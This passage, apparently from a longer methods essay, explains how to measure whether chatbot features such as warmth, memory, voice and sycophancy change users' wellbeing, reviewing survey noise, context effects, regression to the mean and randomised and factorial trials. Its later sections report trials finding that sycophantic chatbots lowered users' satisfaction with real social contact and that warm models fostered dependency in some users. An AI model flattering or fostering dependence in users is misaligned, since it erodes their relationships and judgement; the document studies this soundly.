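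For a single user, there is no average to absorb the error. Jacobson and Truax's reliable change index, which they proposed in 1991 for judging whether a therapy patient had improved, divides a person's change by the amount of change that measurement error alone would typically produce. With a reliability of 0.7, that amount is:

2.0 × √(1 − 0.7) × √2 ≈ 1.55

The √2 is there because both answers contain error. By convention, a change counts as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times this amount, or about 3.04 points. Users can only answer in whole numbers, so an answer would have to change by at least 4 points, such as from 7 to 3, before the makers could be reasonably confident that the change was more than error.

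The threshold depends on how much scores vary. The life satisfaction question in *Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan* had a standard deviation (SD) of 2.34, which would raise the threshold to about 3.6 points. In an Australian survey with an SD of 1.52, it would be about 2.3 points. With either threshold, about one in 20 people who hadn't changed would still pass it, and half of them would appear to have got worse. A "reliable" change may also be temporary, since a bad week can produce one.

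Suppose the warmer tone lowered the scores of one user in ten by 2 points and didn't affect the others. The makers could not identify those users from two answers each, because the threshold is about 3 points. Averaging several answers per person would help. With four answers before the change and four after, and independent errors, the threshold falls to about 1.5 points.

### When the questionnaire causes the change

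In 2008, an election year, Gallup began a large survey of Americans' wellbeing. It asked political questions first, as it had long done, and then asked people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. On 6 April 2009, just after Gallup added a question about people's personal lives between the political questions and the ladder, the average answer jumped by more than it had at any point in the financial crisis. Nothing in that day's news could explain the jump.

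Lucas credits the economist Angus Deaton with showing how much the political questions affected people's ratings of their lives. For the previous three months, interviewers had skipped those questions for a random half of respondents, who placed their lives about 0.6 of a step higher than the other half did. After the new question turned people's attention back to their own lives, the gap shrank to less than 0.1. By comparison, the job losses and lower incomes of 2008 to 2010 should have reduced the national average by only about 0.06.

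The effect also differed between people. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the direction of the United States lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. A company would therefore see a bigger drop if more of the people it surveyed disapproved.

The makers of the warmer assistant could easily repeat the mistake when they add questions about loneliness and other dimensions to their survey. If they put the new questions first, reported life satisfaction might change for that reason alone, and they couldn't be sure in which direction. In the experiment with university students in *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction*, people who first rated particular parts of their lives reported higher overall satisfaction.

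A change caused by the questionnaire starts on the day the questionnaire changes, and it also appears among people who don't use the product. The makers can avoid most of the problem by keeping the life satisfaction question first. If they have to move it, they can give a random half of respondents the old version for a few months and measure the difference.

### Do mood and weather distort the answers?

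Critics of wellbeing surveys often cite *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983), which suggested that people asked about their whole lives may simply report their mood. In one experiment, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event in detail, and then rated their lives. Describing a sad event lowered students' ratings. The effect was much smaller when the experimenters had told them that the room made people feel depressed, because they could then blame the room for how they felt.

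In the other experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people from a student directory on sunny or rainy days. Average life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. The gap disappeared when the interviewer began by asking, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" If weather really had this effect, a single rainy survey day could hide any effect of an assistant's tone.

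Later work gives good reason to doubt the size of the effect. Lucas reports that he and Lawless studied almost a million US residents in 2013 and found no evidence that the day's weather systematically influenced life satisfaction. Yap and others ran nine replications of the mood experiments, each with five to ten times as many people as the originals, and found an effect of about 0.15 SD. Earlier studies of this kind had usually found effects of 1 to 2.5 SD, with an average of just 11 people per condition. Lucas also points out that the original effects on life satisfaction were as large as the usual effect of such exercises on mood itself, which is hard to believe if mood is only one influence on how people rate their lives.

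The dispute isn't completely settled in his favour. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, used about 116,000 answers from an Australian survey that interviews the same people every year, so they could compare each person's answers over time. People reported higher life satisfaction when there was more sunshine. Other studies might miss this partly because active people, who tend to be more satisfied, are often out when the sun is shining and don't answer surveys. The weather had almost no effect on narrower questions, such as satisfaction with one's home or job, and its effect on life satisfaction weakened as people gained experience of the survey.

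Weather probably has a real but small effect. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* (Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, 2017) reports an effect that was statistically significant but small compared with the main social and economic influences on wellbeing. *Can sunshine make you happier* (Dolan, 2025) describes a large Chinese study that found slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days. The gap Schwarz and Clore found in 1983 may also be partly due to which days they sampled. They say their sunny days were the first two of spring after a long grey spell, when students came out to play Frisbee for the first time in months.

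An effect of 0.15 SD is small in a comparison between rich and poor people, but it is larger than the 0.1 SD fall that the makers of the warmer assistant are trying to explain. They should spread each survey over several weeks so that one day's weather or news can't affect everyone who answers.

### Different months and different people

Seasonal effects are easier to deal with because they repeat. In the American survey with the political questions, worry and stress eased around Christmas 2008, during the financial crisis, and then rose again. If the makers surveyed users in December and January, the end of the holidays might explain the whole drop. They could compare this January's drop with last January's, or with the drop among people who never got the new tone.

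A change in who answers can also move the average when nobody's wellbeing has changed. Suppose long-standing users average 7.4 and new users, many of whom signed up during a difficult time, average 6.4. If 80% of respondents to the first survey are long-standing users, the mean is:

(0.8 × 7.4) + (0.2 × 6.4) = 7.2

If the warmer tone gets good publicity and new users make up 40% of the second survey, the mean is:

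(0.6 × 7.4) + (0.4 × 6.4) = 7.0

That exactly matches the fall the makers saw. The fall would disappear if they looked at each group separately, or only at people who had answered both surveys. The second check can mislead, though, because the people who stop answering may be doing badly, or may be doing well and too busy to answer.

Regression to the mean causes trouble whenever a company picks out people because of their scores. Someone who answers 4 when the average is 7.2 is probably less satisfied than most, but has probably also had a bad week or erred on the low side. If the two surveys correlate at 0.7, such users will average about 5 the next time, even if nobody does anything for them:

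7.2 + 0.7 × (4 − 7.2) ≈ 5.0

If the makers offered a special supportive mode to everyone who scored 4, they would see a gain of about a point and might announce it. Users who turn to an assistant at a low point in their lives will tend to improve for the same reason. If this pattern explains the gain, users who started with very high scores will fall back towards the average, and low scorers who never got the supportive mode will improve about as much as those who did.

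### Getting used to things

Some changes in wellbeing are real but don't last. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and others, 2003) followed more than 24,000 people over 15 years. On average, people became more satisfied around the time they married and then drifted back towards their earlier level, a process psychologists call adaptation. People varied widely, though, and those who had reacted strongly at first were often still far from their earlier level years later.

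Adaptation shows up as a quick rise or fall that fades while its cause persists. A user may be delighted with a warmer assistant in the first week and take it for granted by the third month. In a chatbot trial covered later, gains in mood did not last. A company that surveyed users only a week after launch would overstate the benefit, while one that surveyed them only at six months could miss it. For a hedonist, a few pleasant weeks still count for something, so it makes sense to report how long a gain lasted as well as how large it was.

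People may also change how they use the scale, which researchers who study patients' quality of life call response shift. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) distinguish three forms. People's standards may change, so that they now rate as a 7 what they used to rate as a 5. Their priorities may change, so that friendship matters less when they rate their life. Or they may come to understand a term in the question differently, for example by counting conversations with a chatbot as social contact. Any of these could have happened to Ruth.

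Response shift is very hard to tell apart from adaptation using scores alone. If Ruth's loneliness score rises when she stops seeing friends and then returns to normal, she may have adapted and stopped feeling lonely, or she may have forgotten what company was like and lowered her standards. Researchers often check for this by asking people to rate their earlier lives again by today's standards. If Ruth rated her social life a 7 last year and now says it was a 9 back then, her standards may have shifted, although she may also be remembering last year as better than it was.

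Another check is to have people rate short descriptions of invented lives in both surveys. If their ratings of the same descriptions rise, they are probably using the scale more generously. Concrete questions, such as how many evenings someone spent with friends last week, avoid much of this problem.

### Can average happiness be compared at all?

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, object to comparing average scores even when nobody's standards have changed. Averaging assumes that every step on the scale is equal, but the answers only rank people, so nobody knows whether going from 7 to 8 is as big an improvement as going from 6 to 7.

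Suppose everyone answers 7 before a change, and afterwards half answer 5 and half answer 8. The mean falls from 7 to 6.5. Now suppose that, on some true measure of wellbeing, people who answer 5, 7 and 8 are really at 5, 6 and 9. True wellbeing was 6 for everyone before the change, and afterwards it averages:

(5 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7

The same survey answers can show an improvement or a decline, depending on the assumed distribution of underlying happiness. Bond and Lang reversed the standard result in each of nine prominent areas of happiness research by assuming a different distribution that they considered plausible. They also found evidence that different groups use the happiness scale differently.

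If the share of people at or above every step of the scale has fallen, no stretching of the scale can turn the fall in the average into a rise. Bond and Lang would answer that the result still isn't safe, because people who choose the same number aren't all equally happy, and those who answer 7 after a change may be happier than those who answered 7 before it. This problem is serious for questions with three options, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", but less serious with eleven, because each option covers a narrower range.

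Chen, Oparina and colleagues suggest comparing medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. Kaiser and Vendrik argue that many standard results would reverse only if people used the scale very unevenly, and that there is little sign that they do. Their argument seems right for large differences, such as the one between employed and unemployed people, but less convincing for a change of 0.1 SD, especially one that helps some users and harms others.

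Medians won't help the makers of the warmer assistant much, since the middle user probably answered 7 in both surveys. The makers would do better to publish the share of users who gave each answer. If the share who answered 4 or below rose from 8% to 11%, readers could see that more people were reporting low satisfaction without deciding how much each step on the scale is worth. Even a randomised trial wouldn't remove Bond and Lang's objection, because the makers would still have to compare two sets of answers on the same scale.

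### How often to ask

A good measurement schedule depends on how quickly the dimension changes, how well people remember it and how soon the feature is likely to affect it. Mood changes within hours, and people remember it poorly. When a question covers a long period, people tend to answer from general beliefs about how they usually feel, as Robinson and Clore argued in work that Lucas describes.

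Experience sampling prompts people on their phones several times a day to say what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. It could show whether users feel better in the hour after they talk to the assistant, which a monthly survey could not. The day reconstruction method takes less effort. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as having breakfast or walking the dog, and rate how they felt in each.

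Lucas finds that, for measuring someone's stable level of wellbeing, overall questions agree with other evidence, including what the person's friends and relatives say, at least as well as momentary reports do. Frequent questions may also change the answers. In a study of personality by Baird and Lucas, people exaggerated how much they varied between situations when they had to describe themselves in several situations instead of one. Users who rate their mood after every conversation might similarly start to report differences they would otherwise hardly have noticed.

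For the warmer assistant, a reasonable plan might be:

| How often | What to ask about | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Several times a day, for one week at a time | Mood | It changes within hours and people soon forget it |
| Daily, for one week at a time | Sleep, tiredness, regret about the night before | People can judge these best the next morning |
| Weekly | Contact with friends and relatives | People can count the days, and each week includes a weekend |
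| Every two weeks | Loneliness | This matches a question about the past two weeks |
| Monthly | Life satisfaction, autonomy | Most week-to-week movement would be noise |

The interval between measurements should usually be at least as long as the period the question covers. Asking every week about loneliness in the past two weeks would count each week twice, so a single bad week would look like a longer decline.

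Few people would put up with five prompts a day, or 35 a week, for long. The makers could instead prompt a different random group of willing users for one week at a time: before the change, a month after it and six months after it. They will be tempted to fill the gaps between those weeks with proxies from usage logs, but these have their own problems.

A company should set its survey dates before the launch. Suppose users' mood rises in the first week and returns to normal by the third month, while their contact with friends starts to fall only in the fourth. If the company picks its survey date afterwards, it can report a gain, no effect or a loss.

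## Testing whether one feature changed wellbeing

Fixing the survey dates in advance stops a company from picking a flattering result, but it does not show what caused the result. Suppose the fall in life satisfaction after the assistant's change of tone, from 7.2 to 7.0, is too large for survey noise to explain. To attribute the fall to the tone, the makers need to know how the same users would have answered in the same month if the tone had stayed as it was, which no survey records.

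### The comparison nobody can observe

That missing answer is a counterfactual, a fact about what would have happened in other circumstances. For any one user:

effect of the feature = wellbeing with it − wellbeing the same user would have had without it

Each user either has the feature or doesn't during a given period, so the makers can't calculate its effect on any individual. A before-and-after comparison assumes that users' life satisfaction would have stayed at 7.2 without the feature. That assumption is reasonable when testing a light switch, because little else happens in the half second after someone presses it. It is poor for life satisfaction over a month, when some users lose their jobs, an election may fill the news, and the company may replace the assistant's underlying model.

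If the makers give the warmer tone to a random half of users, the other half can supply the missing number. Suppose both halves start at 7.2, and a month later the warm half averages 7.0 and the other half 6.9:

(7.0 − 7.2) − (6.9 − 7.2) = +0.1

The warmer tone would then have raised life satisfaction slightly in a month that was bad for everyone. The makers could also use the same split to test for effects on people who never use the assistant, by surveying the partners of users in both halves.

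A trial by Google DeepMind shows how far a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For a random third, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. For another third it had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and for the rest it knew nothing about them. People with the memory version felt closer to it by about 0.18 points more each day, which over the four days after the first adds up to:

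0.18 × 4 = 0.72

Closeness to the chatbot without memory rose by 0.15 a day, or 0.60 in all. With memory it rose by 0.12 more, a difference well within what chance would produce. Ratings of the chatbot's usefulness and competence also rose in every group, as people got used to it regardless of what it knew about them. A company that had launched memory and surveyed only its users would probably have announced that memory builds closeness.

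A randomised trial measures the effect of everything that differs between the groups, which may include more than the feature in question. On the first day, people using the memory version were 0.35 SD less inclined to take its advice than people using the plain version, even though there was nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the memory version's instructions for personalising answers caused the difference. The trial therefore tested memory and those instructions together.

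If the underlying model changes in the middle of a trial, the comparison stays fair as long as both groups get the new model on the same day, although it then covers the tone's effect on two different models. If the company ships the new model together with the warm tone, so that only the warm group gets it, nobody can separate their effects afterwards. OpenAI had that problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined several changes.

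### Turning warmth up and down

Most trials of a feature compare a system with and without it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead set one trait, relationship-seeking, to five strengths, as a drug trial might compare five doses. Relationship-seeking covers behaviour such as claiming feelings, joking, confiding in the user and showing interest in the user's life.

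The researchers controlled how strongly Meta's Llama-3.1-70B sought a relationship with the user by changing numbers inside the model. As a language model reads text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which the network adjusts layer by layer. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one distant reply. They then searched for a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added at one of the layers and distant replies more likely when subtracted. Adding half the vector has a weaker effect than adding all of it. The five settings ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), and at 0 the model behaved as usual.

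The study steered the model rather than giving it written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can persuade a model to abandon instructions. When simulated users asked the model to be more like a close friend, or more like a tool, models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A separate group of 297 people confirmed that the settings felt progressively warmer and that the replies stayed coherent.

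Steering the model towards warmth also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as the researchers increased the steering from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than they used in the trial. The trial therefore can't show which of the two traits had an effect.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 20 combinations of strength, topic (personal matters or UK policy), and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Before and after the four weeks, participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health.

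The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0 to 100) | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How likeable it was (0 to 100) | +5.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | +0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0 to 100) | +5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Mood straight after a conversation (% of the scale) | +2.5 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
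| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

People enjoyed the warm models more than the cold ones and felt a little better after talking to them, but a month of these conversations made no measurable difference to their emotional health. The mood advantage also shrank by about 1.5 points over 20 sessions, because mood after a conversation fell by 0.12 points per session with the warm models and by 0.04 with the cold ones. Only the half of participants who discussed personal matters rated their mood, so there is no evidence on whether warm models improve people's mood when they discuss policy.

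Appeal and attachment to the model both peaked at the moderate warmth setting, +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Researchers who compared only the unsteered model with the warmest one might have concluded that people don't care much for warmth. The study tested only five settings, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below +0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and put the typical 2025 model at about +0.3. Making such a model a little warmer would probably move it closer to the point of greatest attachment.

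At the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because they had tired of the warm models and partly because they had come to like the cold ones more. Developers usually collect ratings for training from single conversations, when people favor warm models most.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes while enjoying them less each year. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same pattern with AI. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model each day, and wanting by how strongly they agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

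Participants' sadness at the end of the week was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm models than with the cold ones. Sadness rose over the month for everyone, and faster with the warm models, even as those models became less appealing. Participants also felt less understood by the model over time.

The team then estimated a trend in liking and a trend in wanting for each person:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
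|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |

The researchers treat it as a sign of dependency when a person's liking falls while their wanting rises. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. The figure was one extra person for every 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm model to people who discussed policy with a cold one.

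There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Wanting was measured with a single question, asked four times. The main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a participant whose liking fell slightly counts the same as one whose liking fell a lot. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access permanently, so the rise may reflect mild regret that a month-long study was ending, which is not much like craving. The study's ending is less likely to explain the difference between warm and cold models, because both groups lost access at the same time.

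The study also tested behaviour by letting participants choose, at the end, whether to finish immediately or stay to say goodbye to the model for no extra pay. About 44% stayed. Warm models did not get more goodbyes than cold ones overall, because the coldest version got surprisingly many.

### What the single-conversation group can show

Everyone in the main trial talked to an AI for a month, so comparing warm and cold models can't show whether either was better than no AI. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this with a second trial, in which 1,506 people had one session with the model and then no further contact with it until a follow-up survey about a month later.

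After a month, people who had discussed personal matters with an AI had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, by 0.06 SD (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11). The topics were assigned at random, so the topic probably caused the difference. The comparison group matters here because the result could mean that talking about one's problems to an AI does harm, or that debating policy does good.

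The policy group's emotional health was 0.09 SD better than the single-session group's, while the group that discussed personal matters was about the same as the single-session group (a difference of 0.01 SD, interval −0.04 to 0.07). The researchers conclude that conversations about personal problems may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people who sign up for 21 sessions may differ from people who sign up for one, perhaps because they have steadier lives or more free time. The month-long group also had a daily routine, regular payments and weekly educational material. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores and say that the comparison is not causal. The 0.06 SD gap between topics is therefore much better supported than the explanation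 for it.

### Flattery against neutrality

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy, the trait that the steering vector had mixed with warmth. In the longest of five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas. The researchers chose situations in which the person might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that agreeing could do harm.

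All three chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o, with the same instructions on tone and formatting. GPT-4o tends to agree with people even unprompted, so the neutral chatbot's replies went through a language model a second time to remove validating phrases before the user saw them.

People who had used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They were also more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot relative to friends and family (by 0.19 SD). But they spent about as much time with other people, felt about as understood by them, and reported similar moods.

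With roughly 340 people in each group, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about:

√(2 ÷ 340) ≈ 0.077 SD

The true effect on social satisfaction could therefore plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.35 SD. The researchers had listed this outcome in advance, but only as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the effect. For time spent with others, the estimate was −0.03 SD, with a plausible range of about −0.18 to +0.12. This is little reassurance for a company worried that flattery keeps people from their friends, because a fall of 0.1 SD fits the data well.

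Ibrahim and colleagues also offer an explanation for the drop in social satisfaction. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. A statistical analysis suggests that the narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the drop. This evidence is weaker because the study randomly assigned which chatbot people used, but not how understood they felt. Lower satisfaction could itself have narrowed the gap, since someone who has a disappointing month with friends may feel less understood by them.

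The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so its answers can't show how social satisfaction would have changed from week to week without AI. The main result compares flattery with neutrality.

### Voice, text and topic

An earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI varied two features of ChatGPT together. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. All the groups used the chatbot for four weeks. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

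OpenAI's first announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025), reported that people who used voice briefly had better wellbeing, while those who used it for long periods every day had worse wellbeing. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use. In the revised paper, the researchers detected no significant effects of voice or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every group.

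The early results about voice depended on how long people used it, which was not randomly assigned. Suppose an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking for an hour but makes no difference to how long others talk. Heavy users in the voice group will then be lonelier than heavy users in the text group, even if the voice has not changed anyone's loneliness. Grouping people by something they chose after the trial began loses the balance that random assignment provides. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no difference.

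An early version of the paper also reported that participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start. All nine groups used a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare this drop against. Regression to the mean could explain it if people volunteered when they were feeling low. Trials that take AI away from a random half of its users, such as *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), can better measure the overall effect of using AI.

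Fang and colleagues assigned about 327 people to each of text, neutral voice and engaging voice. A comparison of two of these groups that ignores starting scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 SD. Between two of the nine combinations, with 109 people each, the difference would have to be 0.38 SD for the same chance of detection. Adjusting for starting scores could roughly halve both figures for an outcome as stable as loneliness. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to it all evening.

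### Which dimensions moved

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of those who had asked for advice said they had followed it. Their wellbeing had dipped temporarily, but in the longer term it was no different from the hobby group's.

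| Trial | What differed | What moved | No detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Strength of relationship-seeking | Appeal, attachment, mood after a conversation | Emotional health, social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral answers | Satisfaction with social interactions, preference for AI advice | Time with others, feeling understood by people, mood |
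| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, type of conversation | None of the main outcomes | Loneliness, time with people, dependence, problematic use |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | Wellbeing, briefly | Wellbeing after two to three weeks |

Features mostly changed what people thought of the AI and how attached they were to it, and rarely changed how their lives were going in general. This may be because a few minutes a day with a chatbot is a small part of most people's lives. The trials may also have been too short, since a habit that slowly replaces friendships could take more than a month to affect a loneliness score.

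The main exception is social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial. It is a narrow dimension, closely related to what the chatbot was doing, and a survey of mood alone would have missed the change. This is a reason to ask users of the warmer assistant how satisfied they are with their time with other people, as well as how often they see them. The steering trial instead combined loneliness and social connection into one score. If warm models had made people feel less lonely but left them with fewer friends, the two changes could have cancelled out.

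### What a null result rules out

"No significant effect" can mean that a feature does almost nothing or that the trial was too small to tell, and the confidence interval shows which. In the steering trial, the interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so an average effect much larger than 0.05 SD in either direction is unlikely, at least for people like the participants over four weeks. On the warmer assistant's life satisfaction question, which has an SD of 2.0, an effect of 0.05 SD would be a tenth of a point.

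The interval for social health ran from −0.02 to 0.10 SD, which nearly rules out harm but is compatible with a benefit of up to 0.1 SD. Calling both results "no effect" would hide the difference between them.

Even a narrow interval describes only the average effect. If one user in 20 lost a full SD and the rest didn't change, the average would fall by 0.05 SD, which is just inside this interval. Heavy users and people in crisis, who are most likely to be harmed, may be rare in a trial that pays volunteers to chat for ten minutes a day.

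A null result also means little if users never noticed the feature. Kirk and colleagues checked whether users noticed memory by asking them if the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations. People with the memory version averaged 84 out of 100, and people without it averaged 33. The memory group had clearly noticed the feature, and their emotional and social health still didn't change, which makes the null result for memory more convincing.

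The makers of the warmer assistant considered a floor under which no dimension may fall by more than 0.05 SD. If they test the tone on 500 users and compare them with 500 others, the interval will extend about 0.12 SD either side of the estimate:

1.96 × √(2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.12

A company can easily find no evidence of harm by running a small trial. Even if the estimated difference is zero, the company may be unable to rule out a fall in wellbeing twice as large as its own rule allows. Whoever sets the limit should therefore also require the confidence interval to exclude any fall beyond it.

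### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends mainly on the smallest effect worth finding. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. Those two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for a comparison of two equal groups:

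people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

For an effect of 0.1 SD, that is:

15.7 ÷ 0.1² = 1,570 per group

For 0.05 SD, it is:

15.7 ÷ 0.05² = 6,280 per group

The makers would also need 6,280 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that a harmless tone's effect on wellbeing is above their floor of −0.05 SD.

Asking people the same questions before the trial begins saves a great deal. If starting scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, they account for 49% of the variation (0.7²), and adjusting for them leaves 51% of it as noise:

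1,570 × 0.51 ≈ 800 and 6,280 × 0.51 ≈ 3,200

With a single life satisfaction question, the correlation between scores before and after the launch probably won't reach 0.7. If it is 0.6, the makers would need about 1,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. They could raise the correlation by averaging two or three surveys from before the launch, or by using a longer questionnaire. Kirk and colleagues got their narrow intervals with about 800 people on each side of the comparison, partly because they adjusted for starting scores that combined several questionnaires.

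Subtracting each person's starting score from their final score is more familiar but helps less. Compared with ignoring the starting scores, it needs 60% as many people when the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, and more people when the correlation is below 0.5.

Testing several dimensions and losing participants both increase the required sample size. If the makers test four dimensions and want to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%, they might allow each test a quarter of that risk. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would then take about 2,230 people per group instead of 1,570. If a tenth of participants drop out, the makers need to recruit more people to end up with that many.

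Optional features are especially expensive to test. Suppose a voice mode improves the wellbeing of people who use it by 0.1 SD, but only one in five of those offered it ever switches it on. The average effect of offering it is then 0.02 SD:

15.7 ÷ 0.02² = 39,250 per group

People chose whether to switch the feature on, and those who did may have been lonelier to begin with, so a difference in wellbeing between the two groups may not be due to the feature.

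A company with millions of users can find 3,140 people more easily than a researcher can, but it needs them to complete both surveys. If one in 20 invited users does so, the company has to invite about 63,000. It also has to check that the two groups respond at similar rates. If a warm assistant makes contented users more willing to fill in a survey, the warm group will look happier even if the tone had no effect on anyone's wellbeing. The trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and Luettgau all checked for uneven dropout and found none.

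### When features interact

The effect of one feature may depend on the assistant's other features. For example, users might find a warm tone pleasant in an assistant that forgets past conversations but unsettling in one that remembers last month's breakup. Ten features that can each be on or off make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different versions. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between versions requires 1,570 people per version, so testing them all would take about 1.6 million participants.

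A factorial design greatly reduces the number of participants needed by switching each feature on or off at random for each person, independently of the others. With 3,140 participants, about 1,570 have the warm tone and 1,570 don't. The same people also split about evenly on memory, voice and each of the other seven features. Everyone counts towards every comparison, so testing ten features takes no more people than testing one. Only about three people use each of the 1,024 versions, but this doesn't matter because the test isn't meant to judge individual versions.

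Health researchers already use factorial designs to find out which parts of a treatment work. *Optimizing the Context of Support to Improve Outcomes of Internet-Based Self-help* sets out a trial for people with depressive symptoms in which four kinds of support, including email reminders, are each switched on or off, making 16 versions. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of depression treatment with seven components that needed 632 people to detect an effect of 0.2 SD for any one component. Seven separate trials of that size would have needed 4,424 people. The planners accepted a 10% risk of a false positive instead of 5% because they didn't want to discard a useful component too early.

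The design estimates each feature's average effect across all the settings of the others, and this average can mislead. Suppose life satisfaction comes out like this:

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Old tone | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Warm tone | 7.2 | 6.8 |

The warm tone raises wellbeing by 0.2 points without memory and lowers it by 0.2 points with memory, so its average effect is zero. Memory's average effect is −0.2, although it has no effect with the old tone. Someone who read only the averages would keep the warm tone and remove memory. That happens to give the best result here, but the same averages would lead a company that had already promised its users memory to keep the warm tone, which would lower the users' wellbeing by 0.2 points.

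To find the interaction, the makers have to compare the tone's effect with memory on against its effect with memory off. That comparison uses four groups, each a quarter of the participants, so its standard error is twice as large and it takes four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. In the table, the tone's effect swings from +0.1 SD to −0.1 SD, a difference of 0.2 SD, and 3,140 people would be enough to detect it. If memory only halved the benefit of warmth, from 0.1 to 0.05 SD, they would need about 50,000:

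4 × (2 × 6,280) ≈ 50,000

A factorial trial can detect when one feature reverses another's effect, but it will usually miss when one only weakens another's. Ten features form 45 pairs, so if the makers test every pair at the 5% level, they can expect two or three false alarms even when no features interact. They would do better to name beforehand a few pairs that are likely to interact, such as warmth and memory.

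Luettgau and colleagues used a factorial design for the conversations about personal problems, varying whether the chatbot followed safety guidance drawn from therapy, whether it gave concrete steps, and whether it had personal information about the user. People whose chatbot had this information followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up. In the steering trial, however, memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The results may differ because one chatbot had survey answers and the other had summaries of past conversations, so "personalisation" could refer to two different features.

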